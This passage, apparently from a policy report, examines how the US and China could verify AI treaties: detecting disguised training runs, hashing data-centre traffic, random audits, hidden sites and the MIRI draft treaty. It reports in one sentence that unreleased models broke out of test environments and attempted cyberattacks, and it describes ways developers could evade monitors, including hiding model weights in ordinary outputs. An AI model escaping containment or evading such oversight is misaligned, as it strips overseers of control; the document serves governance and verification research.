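Researchers have since looked for ways to rely less on the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One is security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The other three (whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff) depend on people and are most useful for finding undeclared sites. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating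 would have to defeat several at once.

Features built into a chip would reveal the most about its work, but the two governments are unlikely to trust the same chip. China's regulator suspects that Nvidia's H20 contains backdoors, and Washington would probably not accept Huawei's assurances about its Ascend chips. Taking a sample apart would not rule out tampering, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding components, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

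*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, argues that researchers should largely give up on building a processor that both rivals trust. It cites nuclear arms control, where specialists tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Under the draft's proposal, each side would use its own computers and compare the results. The two sides would share only parts that both can inspect, such as fibre splitters, which are little more than two strands of glass fused together.

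### Telling training from other work

Training looks physically different from ordinary use. To answer a question, a model passes data forward through its layers. In training, the chips also work backwards through the layers to calculate how the model should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. They then update the model, which causes a brief, recognisable dip in power use.

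Two experiments tested whether a program could identify training from such signs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce every second, including temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cable, which recorded five seconds at a time. Both teams then disguised training to see whether their own programs would miss it.

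| | Built-in readings | Clamp on the power cable |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware tested | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips together | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest disguises, when new to the program | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Slowdown | None measurable | None expected, since the clamp only senses current |
| Who controls the evidence | The operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | The verifier, who must protect the sensor |

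The lack of slowdown matters because an earlier method, which used a more detailed profiling tool, made the monitored work 13 to 54 times slower. Rahman and Tajdari also found that training on several chips at once was easier to recognise than training on one. Their program detected at least 99.6 per cent of it, even when it was disguised in ways new to the program. That is encouraging because a run near 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of chips, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

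False alarms would be a serious problem. The same program wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are secretly training a model. The program would raise about 990 correct alarms and 3,000 false ones. The verifier could look for alarms that persist for days across a whole cluster. This would remove most random errors, but not false alarms from a legitimate job that resembles training and runs on every chip in a building.

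Disguising a training run also slows it down, which gives the rival longer to find it. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same slowdown applied to a large cluster, a run that should take 29 days would take between 40 and 94.

To verify a cap, the verifier has to recognise training and also know how many operations went into each model. A developer may train as many models as it likes below the cap, so detecting training does not by itself show that the cap was broken. The verifier needs records of the work to establish the number of operations.

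### Recording traffic without reading it

A government could ask the other side's developers to keep such records, but it would then have to trust them not to rewrite the records later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that prevents this. The gateway would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner kept the data. If the verifier later asked about a particular hour, the owner would have to submit data matching that hour's hashes to a secure facility for checking. The owner would therefore be committed to one record of the data before learning which parts the verifier would examine.

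The owner also needs assurance that the gateway isn't passing secrets to the verifier. A fibre splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, and the owner can recompute the hashes to confirm that only the hashes are being sent. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side contributes half of the process for generating them, so neither can choose the result.

This design is meant to stop a forbidden model from leaving the building unnoticed, though a developer could still train one inside. It might not prevent even that, because a model's ordinary answers can carry hidden data. In the worst case for a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate a leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. The leak depends on small differences between one run of a model and the next. It would shrink towards zero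 if auditors could reproduce every answer exactly, and DeepSeek has published software that makes this possible for its V4 model.

Taps inside the building could capture traffic from the training itself, but they are harder to install. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a tap on the links between racks misses traffic that stays within a rack. The links that carry training data between chips are extremely fast, so recording all their traffic would be expensive. The low-trust design would probably sample it instead.

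### How many records to check

The verifier does not need to check every record. If a fraction f of the records is false, a single random check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest one. The chance that n checks all do so is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so this approach suits very large data centres.

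The formula gives a fairly hopeful result for the cap. Suppose a country has a million declared chips, all as fast as those in the earlier example, and records what each chip does each hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the year's total. The share is the same whether the developer uses 100,000 chips for a month or 10,000 for most of a year. If the developer falsified the records of the run, about 380 random checks over the year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

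This assumes that a check always exposes a false record. To expose one, an auditor would re-run a sample of the recorded work and compare the results. The owner would have to log details such as the type of chip, the software version and how the work was divided, because each can change the last few digits of a calculation. Exact repetition already works in demonstrations when a model is answering users. Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on all earlier steps and involves many chips at once. One reader of the low-trust design objected that developers would have to freeze their software to keep training repeatable, and that serious work would then move to unmonitored machines.

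Honest errors would also cause trouble. If technical faults spoil one record in a thousand, 300 checks will turn up at least one bad record about 26 per cent of the time, even if nobody has cheated. Treating every bad record as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate individual faults, but leaves the investigation procedure for later work.

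The re-checked records must also account for enough of the owner's chip-hours that the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. Power sensors provide a second total for comparison. If they show a month of heavy work and the confirmed records cover only three weeks of it, the owner must explain the remaining week.

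### A data centre that both sides trust

Someone has to re-run the sampled work, but the data may include an unreleased model and customers' conversations. The owner will not give these to a rival, and the rival will not accept the owner's report on them. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre that would do the agreed calculation and release only the result.

Under the low-trust design, such a facility might work without a computer that both sides trust. It would contain at least three small clusters built from different components, including one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would receive the same evidence and run the same check. An answer would leave the room only if all the clusters produced it, and it would normally contain no more than a list of the records checked. If the answers differed, the two sides would investigate.

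Cankaya prefers to put one of these facilities, which could be as small as three racks, inside each monitored data centre so that secrets don't have to leave the site. But more facilities mean more places where a secret could leak, and the verifier's own equipment would be processing the owner's most valuable data. Even a tiny leak from one of these facilities would be unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing facilities of this kind "a tall order".

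Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually remove the need for the room. In such a proof, the owner's computer produces evidence that a calculation was correct without revealing the data in it. These proofs are slow to produce. One published system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a fairly small language model over about 2,000 pieces of text. Random checks need few proofs, however, and 100 chips could produce about 11,000 a day, according to the low-trust design. If none showed a violation, they would rule out violations in more than about 0.03 per cent of a 200,000-chip site's answers. These figures are for answering users with a small model, and proofs for frontier training are much further off.

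### Who would have to enter the building

Most of these methods require foreigners, or people acting for them, to enter a data centre at least once. The exceptions rely on features that manufacturers would build into the chips.

| Method | Access at installation | Access afterwards | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging inside the chip | None, if the factory fits it | Sampled chips go to an inspector or a neutral site | Proposal; many existing chips are unsuitable |
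| Built-in readings | None, if the factory protects them | None in principle | Tested on up to eight chips; still needs tamper-proof readings |
| Clamp on the power cable | Every monitored machine | Probably continuous monitoring on site | Tested on one chip |
| Network gateway | Every outside connection | Guards and sampled inspections | Design and a slow software simulation |
| Jointly trusted facility | The room and all its connections | Continuous guarding | Design only |

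The third column is a problem for a government that would accept only one visit. The owner could reroute a cable around an unguarded tap, so the low-trust design calls for constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the verifier's cabling and everyone who goes in. Some of this could be automatic. Sensors could detect suspicious radio signals and send out nothing except an alarm, and optical parts could be easy to unplug, so that the owner could send a randomly chosen one to a laboratory. Cankaya does not think that seals and cameras can replace physical security against a determined state.

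The draft agreement on superintelligence is stricter. It requires continuous on-site verification of how declared data centres use their chips. Where the available methods are too weak, the owner must switch the chips off.

A cheaper option is to restrict what the chips can do instead of recording what they do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups requires. The verifier would not need to see any code, but would have to inspect the cabling and make sure nobody changed it. The owner would no longer be able to use those chips for legitimate training.

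The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot, on a rack of H200 chips, that combines network taps with re-running. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo's account of the two projects does not yet include results. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000.

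Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around both the on-chip and the attached devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods needed years of development. Experiments since then have made verification look more feasible but haven't shown that a complete system works. If the United States and China agreed on a cap now, they could use the people-based methods immediately and some crude accounting soon afterwards, but these would not satisfy a suspicious intelligence agency.

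### Does reinforcement learning hide training?

The methods above are easiest to apply to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The developer then adjusts the model to make such attempts more likely. Chips do the same physical work when the model attempts a task as when it answers a user.

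If a run uses 10²⁶ operations, 80 per cent of them on attempts and 20 per cent on changing the model, a monitor that recognises only the changes would count 2 × 10²⁵, well under the cap. The experiments do not show how serious this problem is. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, recorded three kinds of training, none of them reinforcement learning.

The best reply is to check which model is running, because a model changes during training but not while it only serves users. If the owner has committed to records that identify the exact model behind each answer, an auditor can re-run a sample with the declared model. The results will differ if the model actually used had changed. One claim of this type that Amodo hopes to make provable is that a data centre is running one specific model that has passed certain tests.

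The rule would also have to define which operations count towards the limit. The two governments could count those that produce any attempt a developer uses for training. But a developer might save conversations with paying customers and train on them months later. The treaty would have to say whether the operations that produced those conversations, which were ordinary use at the time, count once the developer trains on them.

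### Training at many sites

Developers can also divide a large training run among many small sites. This is considerably less efficient, but Rahman concludes that they could exceed every existing legal threshold this way.

If both sides have declared the sites, this makes little difference to random checks. The calculation above covered all the chips in a country, and a check is just as likely to find a false record in a small building as in a large one. Training that actually runs across several sites would complicate the gateway, because the sites would exchange an enormous amount of data. Cankaya suggests treating each site as an island and sampling the cables between them at random, but expects very large clusters to make such training mostly unnecessary.

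Undeclared sites are the main danger. Rahman's strongest countermeasures are a chip register, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence work. A training run split across sites needs more hardware than a concentrated one, so an accurate count of chips would make a split run harder to supply. Rahman would also change the rule for registering a cluster to count the chips' memory as well as their speed.

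### The same ability for less compute

A fixed cap would not hold back AI for long, even with perfect verification, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to an estimate that Rahman uses, pre-training has become about three times more efficient each year. The table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, again assuming a country with a million of the same chips.

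| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Random checks a year for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 380 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 1,130 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 3,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 10,200 |

After two years, a developer that stayed at the 10²⁶ cap could legally train a model that would have required nine times as much compute when the cap was set. To stop the models developers could legally train from becoming more capable, the two governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. As the last column shows, their auditors would then need three times as many checks each year and would have less time to react to a secret run.

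An agreement might slow the research. Rahman assumes a gain of 50 per cent a year under a strict treaty. At that rate, the same model would still need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Slowing gains to this rate would require limits on the research as well as on the training.

Another option is to combine the cap with tests of ability. Shavit's example is a rule that a coding model trained with more than a certain number of operations must stay below a certain score. This would track the danger more closely than a cap alone, but the rival would have to trust the test results as well as the operation count.

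Shavit was less worried about rising training efficiency, because the runs that most concern society may be those near the frontier, which should stay large and easy to detect. This argument is reasonable while the frontier keeps moving. Under a cap, however, the frontier would stop moving, and rising efficiency would allow smaller and less visible runs to reach it each year.

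## A moratorium on training more powerful models

A moratorium would forbid developers in both countries to train any model more powerful than the best existing ones. It can tolerate much less cheating than a compute cap. A developer that exceeds a cap by 20 per cent probably gets a model only a little better than the legal ones, but one that keeps training more powerful models during a moratorium gives its country the only AI in the world that is still improving.

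The reward for cheating also grows the longer the halt lasts. Suppose a secret project starts level with everyone else and improves its models at a fifth of the usual speed. It would fall behind in an open race, but during a halt it gains 2.4 months of ordinary progress on its rivals each year, so after five years it is a year ahead. G therefore keeps rising in the earlier deterrence condition, and p or L must rise with it for the condition to hold.

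### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Like an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

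MIRI's ban is formally a cap on training compute, initially set at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. This is far below the frontier, so new models could overtake existing ones only with much better training methods, which the draft also bans people from researching. MIRI's researchers would rather limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. People could keep using today's models, and developers could train small new ones, but any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

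### Gathering the chips and keeping some of them off

The first step is to put the chips where somebody can monitor them. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that it has declared to an international technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely.

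Every 90 days, each government would update a chip register listing types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Each government would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction, so a government could not remove working chips from the count by reporting them as scrap.

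An appendix to the draft agreement suggests starting with the largest clusters, which could reach the ban fastest and are the easiest to find:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time allowed for registering it | Usefulness of satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1 day | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days | Some |
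| 100 | 117 days | 100 days | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Into the second year | None |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. The last row does not fit the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, presumably because clusters that small would be hard to find.

How easily a moratorium can be verified depends heavily on how much training compute it allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit, ranging from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the lower limit in about a day but would need more than three years to exceed the higher one. However, the higher limit would also allow far more powerful models.

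Where inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or instruments would have to confirm continuously that they stayed off. This is probably the easiest check in the plan. A hall of 100,000 H100s draws about 145 megawatts when running and almost nothing when switched off, so inspectors could use a meter on the supply cable without seeing any models or code. The meter would not show whether the chips were still inside, so inspectors would also need cameras and occasional counts of the chips.

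Chip counts and camera monitoring could start immediately. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is still years away. Baker and colleagues also propose checking data centre designs for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

A more serious gap is that MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Both governments would insist on this, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose such a site.

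### Finding a site that nobody declared

Everything so far concerns chips that a government has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty is most likely to fail at detecting hidden sites, because the signs of a data centre are weaker when it is smaller.

In a sample of sites that nobody was trying to hide, a program that looks for data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four below that. The larger sites stand out because they have big cooling towers beside a fairly small building, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a supermarket or a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

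This is a single study, and recognising a data centre is easier than finding an unknown one in a country the size of China. Epoch AI's analysts, who have to search for data centres, struggle to find those below 100 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability of detecting sites that a government hides on purpose, because too much depends on what intelligence agencies can do. They think that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed site might escape notice once it was running, though satellites would probably catch its construction or maintenance. It also concludes that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

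The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A*, which sets out the group's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan puts the share of AI computing in large, declarable data centres at about 99 per cent.

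That estimate is about chips, not sites, and it relies on good records, which smuggled chips lack. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would find them, but a government preparing to cheat could start collecting them before signing an agreement.

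Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. If one government held all of them, could run them as a single cluster, and got the same speed from each as in the earlier examples, the chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten days.

The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. A day is not long enough to empty a large data centre unseen, because 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing more than 160 tonnes in total. But 100 H100s fill only 13 servers, which somebody could drive away before the officials arrived.

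Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so the chance of finding a hidden data centre would depend on how far intelligence had narrowed the search. If satellites have narrowed it to 200 suspicious buildings, one of which hides a data centre, 20 visits have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If spies have cut the list to 30, the chance rises to 67 per cent.

Either country could also veto an inspection of its own sites, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as its model, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the council. A veto would look suspicious, but a government that was complying with the moratorium would also use it to protect a secret weapons laboratory. One possible way around the veto,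 suggested in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is for an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve search warrants.

### What people could reveal

Hiding chips takes builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview such researchers and track where they work.

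Researchers' unexplained disappearance from public view can be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If 80 well-known AI researchers left their jobs in the same spring and nobody could say where they had gone, a foreign intelligence service would draw a similar conclusion.

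The interviews look weaker. The researcher's own government may oversee them, which guards against bullying, but an engineer on a secret Chinese project might then have to expose it in front of a Chinese official. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sponsoring research into lie detection. Even with a fairly good test, most alarms would be false if few researchers were lying. If 50 of the 5,000 researchers worked on a secret project, and the test caught 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest people, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

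Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. MIRI's draft would protect employees, suppliers, officials and their families, cancel any contract that bound them to silence, and require governments to offer them asylum. If a hidden project employed 500 people, each with the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of speaking out used earlier for Chinese employees, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 39 per cent.

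Asylum helps only those who manage to leave, and their evidence may come very late. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The photographs were excellent evidence, but by 1986 Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost two decades.

### How much warning is enough?

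Breakout time is the period between a government's decision to break the halt and the moment it has a model that the other side cannot match or stop. Detection is useful only if it leaves the other side enough time to respond before that moment.

Suppose a country needs a training run of 10²⁷ operations to overtake its rival. If it expelled the inspectors and used a million declared chips, each as fast as those in the earlier examples, it could finish the run in 29 days. Everyone would know about the expulsion at once but would have less than a month to act.

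With 50,000 hidden chips, the same run would take 19 months. If the rival needed four months to respond, it would have to find the site within the first 15. If it had a 10 per cent chance of finding the site each month, it would have a 79 per cent chance of doing so in time.

Better training methods would quickly shorten the hidden run. If the same model needed a third as many operations, which is about one year's progress at recent rates, the run would take just over six months. The warning would then have to come within just over two months, and the chance of that is about 22 per cent. This effect is a large part of MIRI's case for banning research as well as training.

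The draft agreement gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Sanctions could follow and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres, which the other members would promise not to treat as aggression. These penalties are severe on paper, but a government tempted to cheat may doubt that anybody would order a strike, because an American attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The more believable threat is that the injured side would resume its own training, which works only if it has kept the people and equipment ready.

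MIRI considered lengthening the breakout time by destroying the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided that this would give up too many uses of AI. It also considers having the two governments install off-switches in each other's data centres, which would help against an open breakout but not against a secret site.

MIRI replies, more fundamentally, that the incentive to cheat is illusory because everybody loses a race to superintelligence. For leaders who believe this, G is small and moderate verification might be enough. But the leaders would have to agree on where the danger begins. A president who thinks superintelligence is still several steps away may see the next step as safe and very useful.

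Plan A would address the temptation to run a hidden project by slowing development without stopping it. A hidden project would then have to keep up with open ones that were still advancing, and Rodriguez and Cox report Plan A's argument that a project using smuggled chips could not. They put the cost of the first verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Judged on verification alone, a slowdown looks better than a moratorium, but it does not address the concerns of people who think even slow progress is too dangerous.

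### The argument over slowing down

MIRI accepts that the political will for its treaty does not exist. But in September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development of frontier AI, after unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also urged Washington to cut off China's supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and to stop Chinese developers from getting round these limits through smuggling or rented computing overseas. The Chinese commerce ministry read the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarked that the ministry was treating one executive's personal post as if it were White House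 policy.

The state-run *Global Times* collected similar reactions from Chinese researchers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, but this has little bearing on whether slowing down is wise. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, had a better objection: Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation, yet openly wants to widen the American lead first. Scher and Thiergart note that the two aims are compatible in one way, because export controls reduce the number of governments that must cooperate on verification. But China, the target of those controls, is one of the governments that would still need to cooperate.

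Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening "throttling", which presumably means tighter limits on China's AI industry. Their premise seems right, because a halt at today's level would leave American companies with the strongest models for as long as it lasted, possibly decades. The threat might work, but it would also confirm what the commerce ministry already believes.

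Trump has the opposite worry. He objects to a halt because he wants to preserve American leadership, which is a little odd, because a halt would preserve the current lead and only prevent a bigger one. Both governments can believe they would lose by stopping, as long as each expects to gain ground by continuing. Neither has much reason to stop alone. MIRI guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

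A moratorium could let Chinese developers train up to the current American level before the halt began, so that China would give up less. This would make verification harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted catch-up runs from runs that exceeded that level, and a model's abilities are known only after training. The United States could instead guarantee Chinese users access to the best American models. That would require no extra training, but Anthropic currently bars majority Chinese-owned companies from its services.

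### A short pause at named sites

The two governments could try a much smaller pause, of perhaps 60 days, at a few data centres that both can already see, such as Colossus 2 and Horinger. Without inspectors, they could verify more if the data centres shut down completely than if they only stopped training.

A complete shutdown would be visible because the cooling fans would stop. The buildings would also cool down, and Wasil and colleagues regard infrared imaging as particularly promising for detecting heat from computing equipment. Satellites pass over only at intervals, so a site could run between passes, but repeatedly stopping and restarting a large training job for two months would be impractical.

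A shutdown would also be expensive and would affect the two sites unequally. At the speeds used earlier, Colossus 2 would lose about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 60 days and Horinger about 1.7 × 10²⁶, a ratio of 18 to one. Colossus 2's customers would lose their service. The companies would much prefer to stop only the training and keep serving users.

Satellites could not confirm a pause in training, because the buildings would stay hot whether or not training had stopped, but an electricity meter might. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a program could pick out training that keeps many chips in step from a load declared as ordinary use, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. The program judges five minutes of readings at a time, so with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest site would set off about 170 alarms in 60 days. The other side would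 therefore have to look for an improbably high number of alarms. Without inspectors on site, it would also have to rely on the owner's guarantee that the readings came from the real cable.

Whichever version they chose, the pause would provide no evidence about activity at other sites. A developer could move its training to an unlisted building or to rented chips abroad, and could use the pause to prepare data for the next run. The short duration would limit the gain from cheating, since the other side would stop training for only 60 days.

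A cheaper first step would be for each country to switch off one data center building on an agreed date and restart it without announcing when. Each side could estimate the other's restart date from satellite images, then compare its estimate with the true date once the other revealed it. If the estimates were off by weeks, both governments would know that they could not rely on satellites to police a longer halt.

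## Limits on using AI to do AI research

During a halt in training, researchers could still look for better training methods, and each one they found would shorten a secret training run. AI models now do much of this research. Some politicians and researchers want to ban or slow this use of AI because they fear that models that help build better models will bring progress too fast for people to control. Apart from the military pledge, a limit on this use is probably the hardest of the eight measures to verify, because the banned activity is ordinary use of a model inside a company.

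### What would the rule forbid?

AI building better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but definitions differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which did not yet exist. Rhodium Group treats it as a spectrum, since developers have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, uses the broadest definition, counting any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automating it.

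US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar bill. His ban would carry criminal penalties and last until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes Congress more likely to vote on such a ban, though Trump could veto it.

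A company could comply with a ban on full self-improvement alone by keeping one person in the process, even if that person had only seconds for each decision, like the officer approving 2,400 targets in a shift. If the ban instead used CSET's definition, leading developers would be in breach on the first day. For example, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. A workable rule would have to fall between the two and name particular tasks, such as choosing experiments or changing training code without review.

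At least one published plan, MIRI's draft treaty, would bind both countries, and its research ban would presumably cover research done by AI. Anthropic has offered something looser, saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause would need laboratories in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

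The temptation to cheat depends on what full AI self-improvement would do, which is disputed. Rhodium Group describes one camp that expects it to give the leading country a decisive advantage and another that expects its effects to arrive gradually. If the first camp is right, the gain from cheating (G in the earlier deterrence condition) is enormous. If the second is right, a small breach would gain little, and imperfect verification might be enough.

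### The same model doing two jobs

Anthropic gives an example of AI being used in AI research. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. This would normally take a person two or three days.

Claude's work here accelerated AI research, but Claude would do much the same for a bank whose payment system kept crashing. Monitoring devices that can tell training from ordinary use would classify both jobs as ordinary use. They identify the workload, whereas a limit on AI research depends on its purpose. To establish the purpose, a verifier would need to know four things:

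| What to check | Evidence needed | Do current projects try to prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | Records that identify the exact model, with samples re-run | Yes |
| How much compute it uses | Chip counts and records of each chip's work | Yes, as part of broader designs |
| Who is using it | Account records tied to real people and teams | Not among the main published claims |
| What the task is for | The text going in and coming out, and often its context | In principle, in one draft design |

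Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists three example claims: that a set of chips is running a specific tested model, that the chips are only running models and not training them, and that training follows agreed code and data. All three would be useful, but none would show what a model is being used for. A company could prove that its chips were only running an approved model while using that model to design the next one. Amodo mentions internal AI research as a case where someone might want to check which model is running.

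*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes the use of approved models for forbidden work as the hardest breach to catch. Random checks in Cankaya's design would therefore compare samples of a model's work with a list of banned uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The two governments could add AI research to the list, but they would have trouble defining it for a checking program. A request to speed up a matrix calculation, for example, could come from a weather service or a team training a new model.

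Suppose 1 per cent of a model's work is forbidden research, and the company disguises it so well that the checker detects only one piece in ten. The verifier would then need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen pieces of work for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one that is forbidden. If the checker also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate work, the verifier would get about 30 false alarms and three real ones. To tell the real alarms from the false ones, an investigator would have to read the surrounding work, which would expose the company's research plans or its customers' business.

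*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems produce extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. But the logs help only if the auditor has all of them. A developer's researcher could use another company's model through a private account, or run an open-weight model on rented chips, leaving no record in the developer's own data centres.

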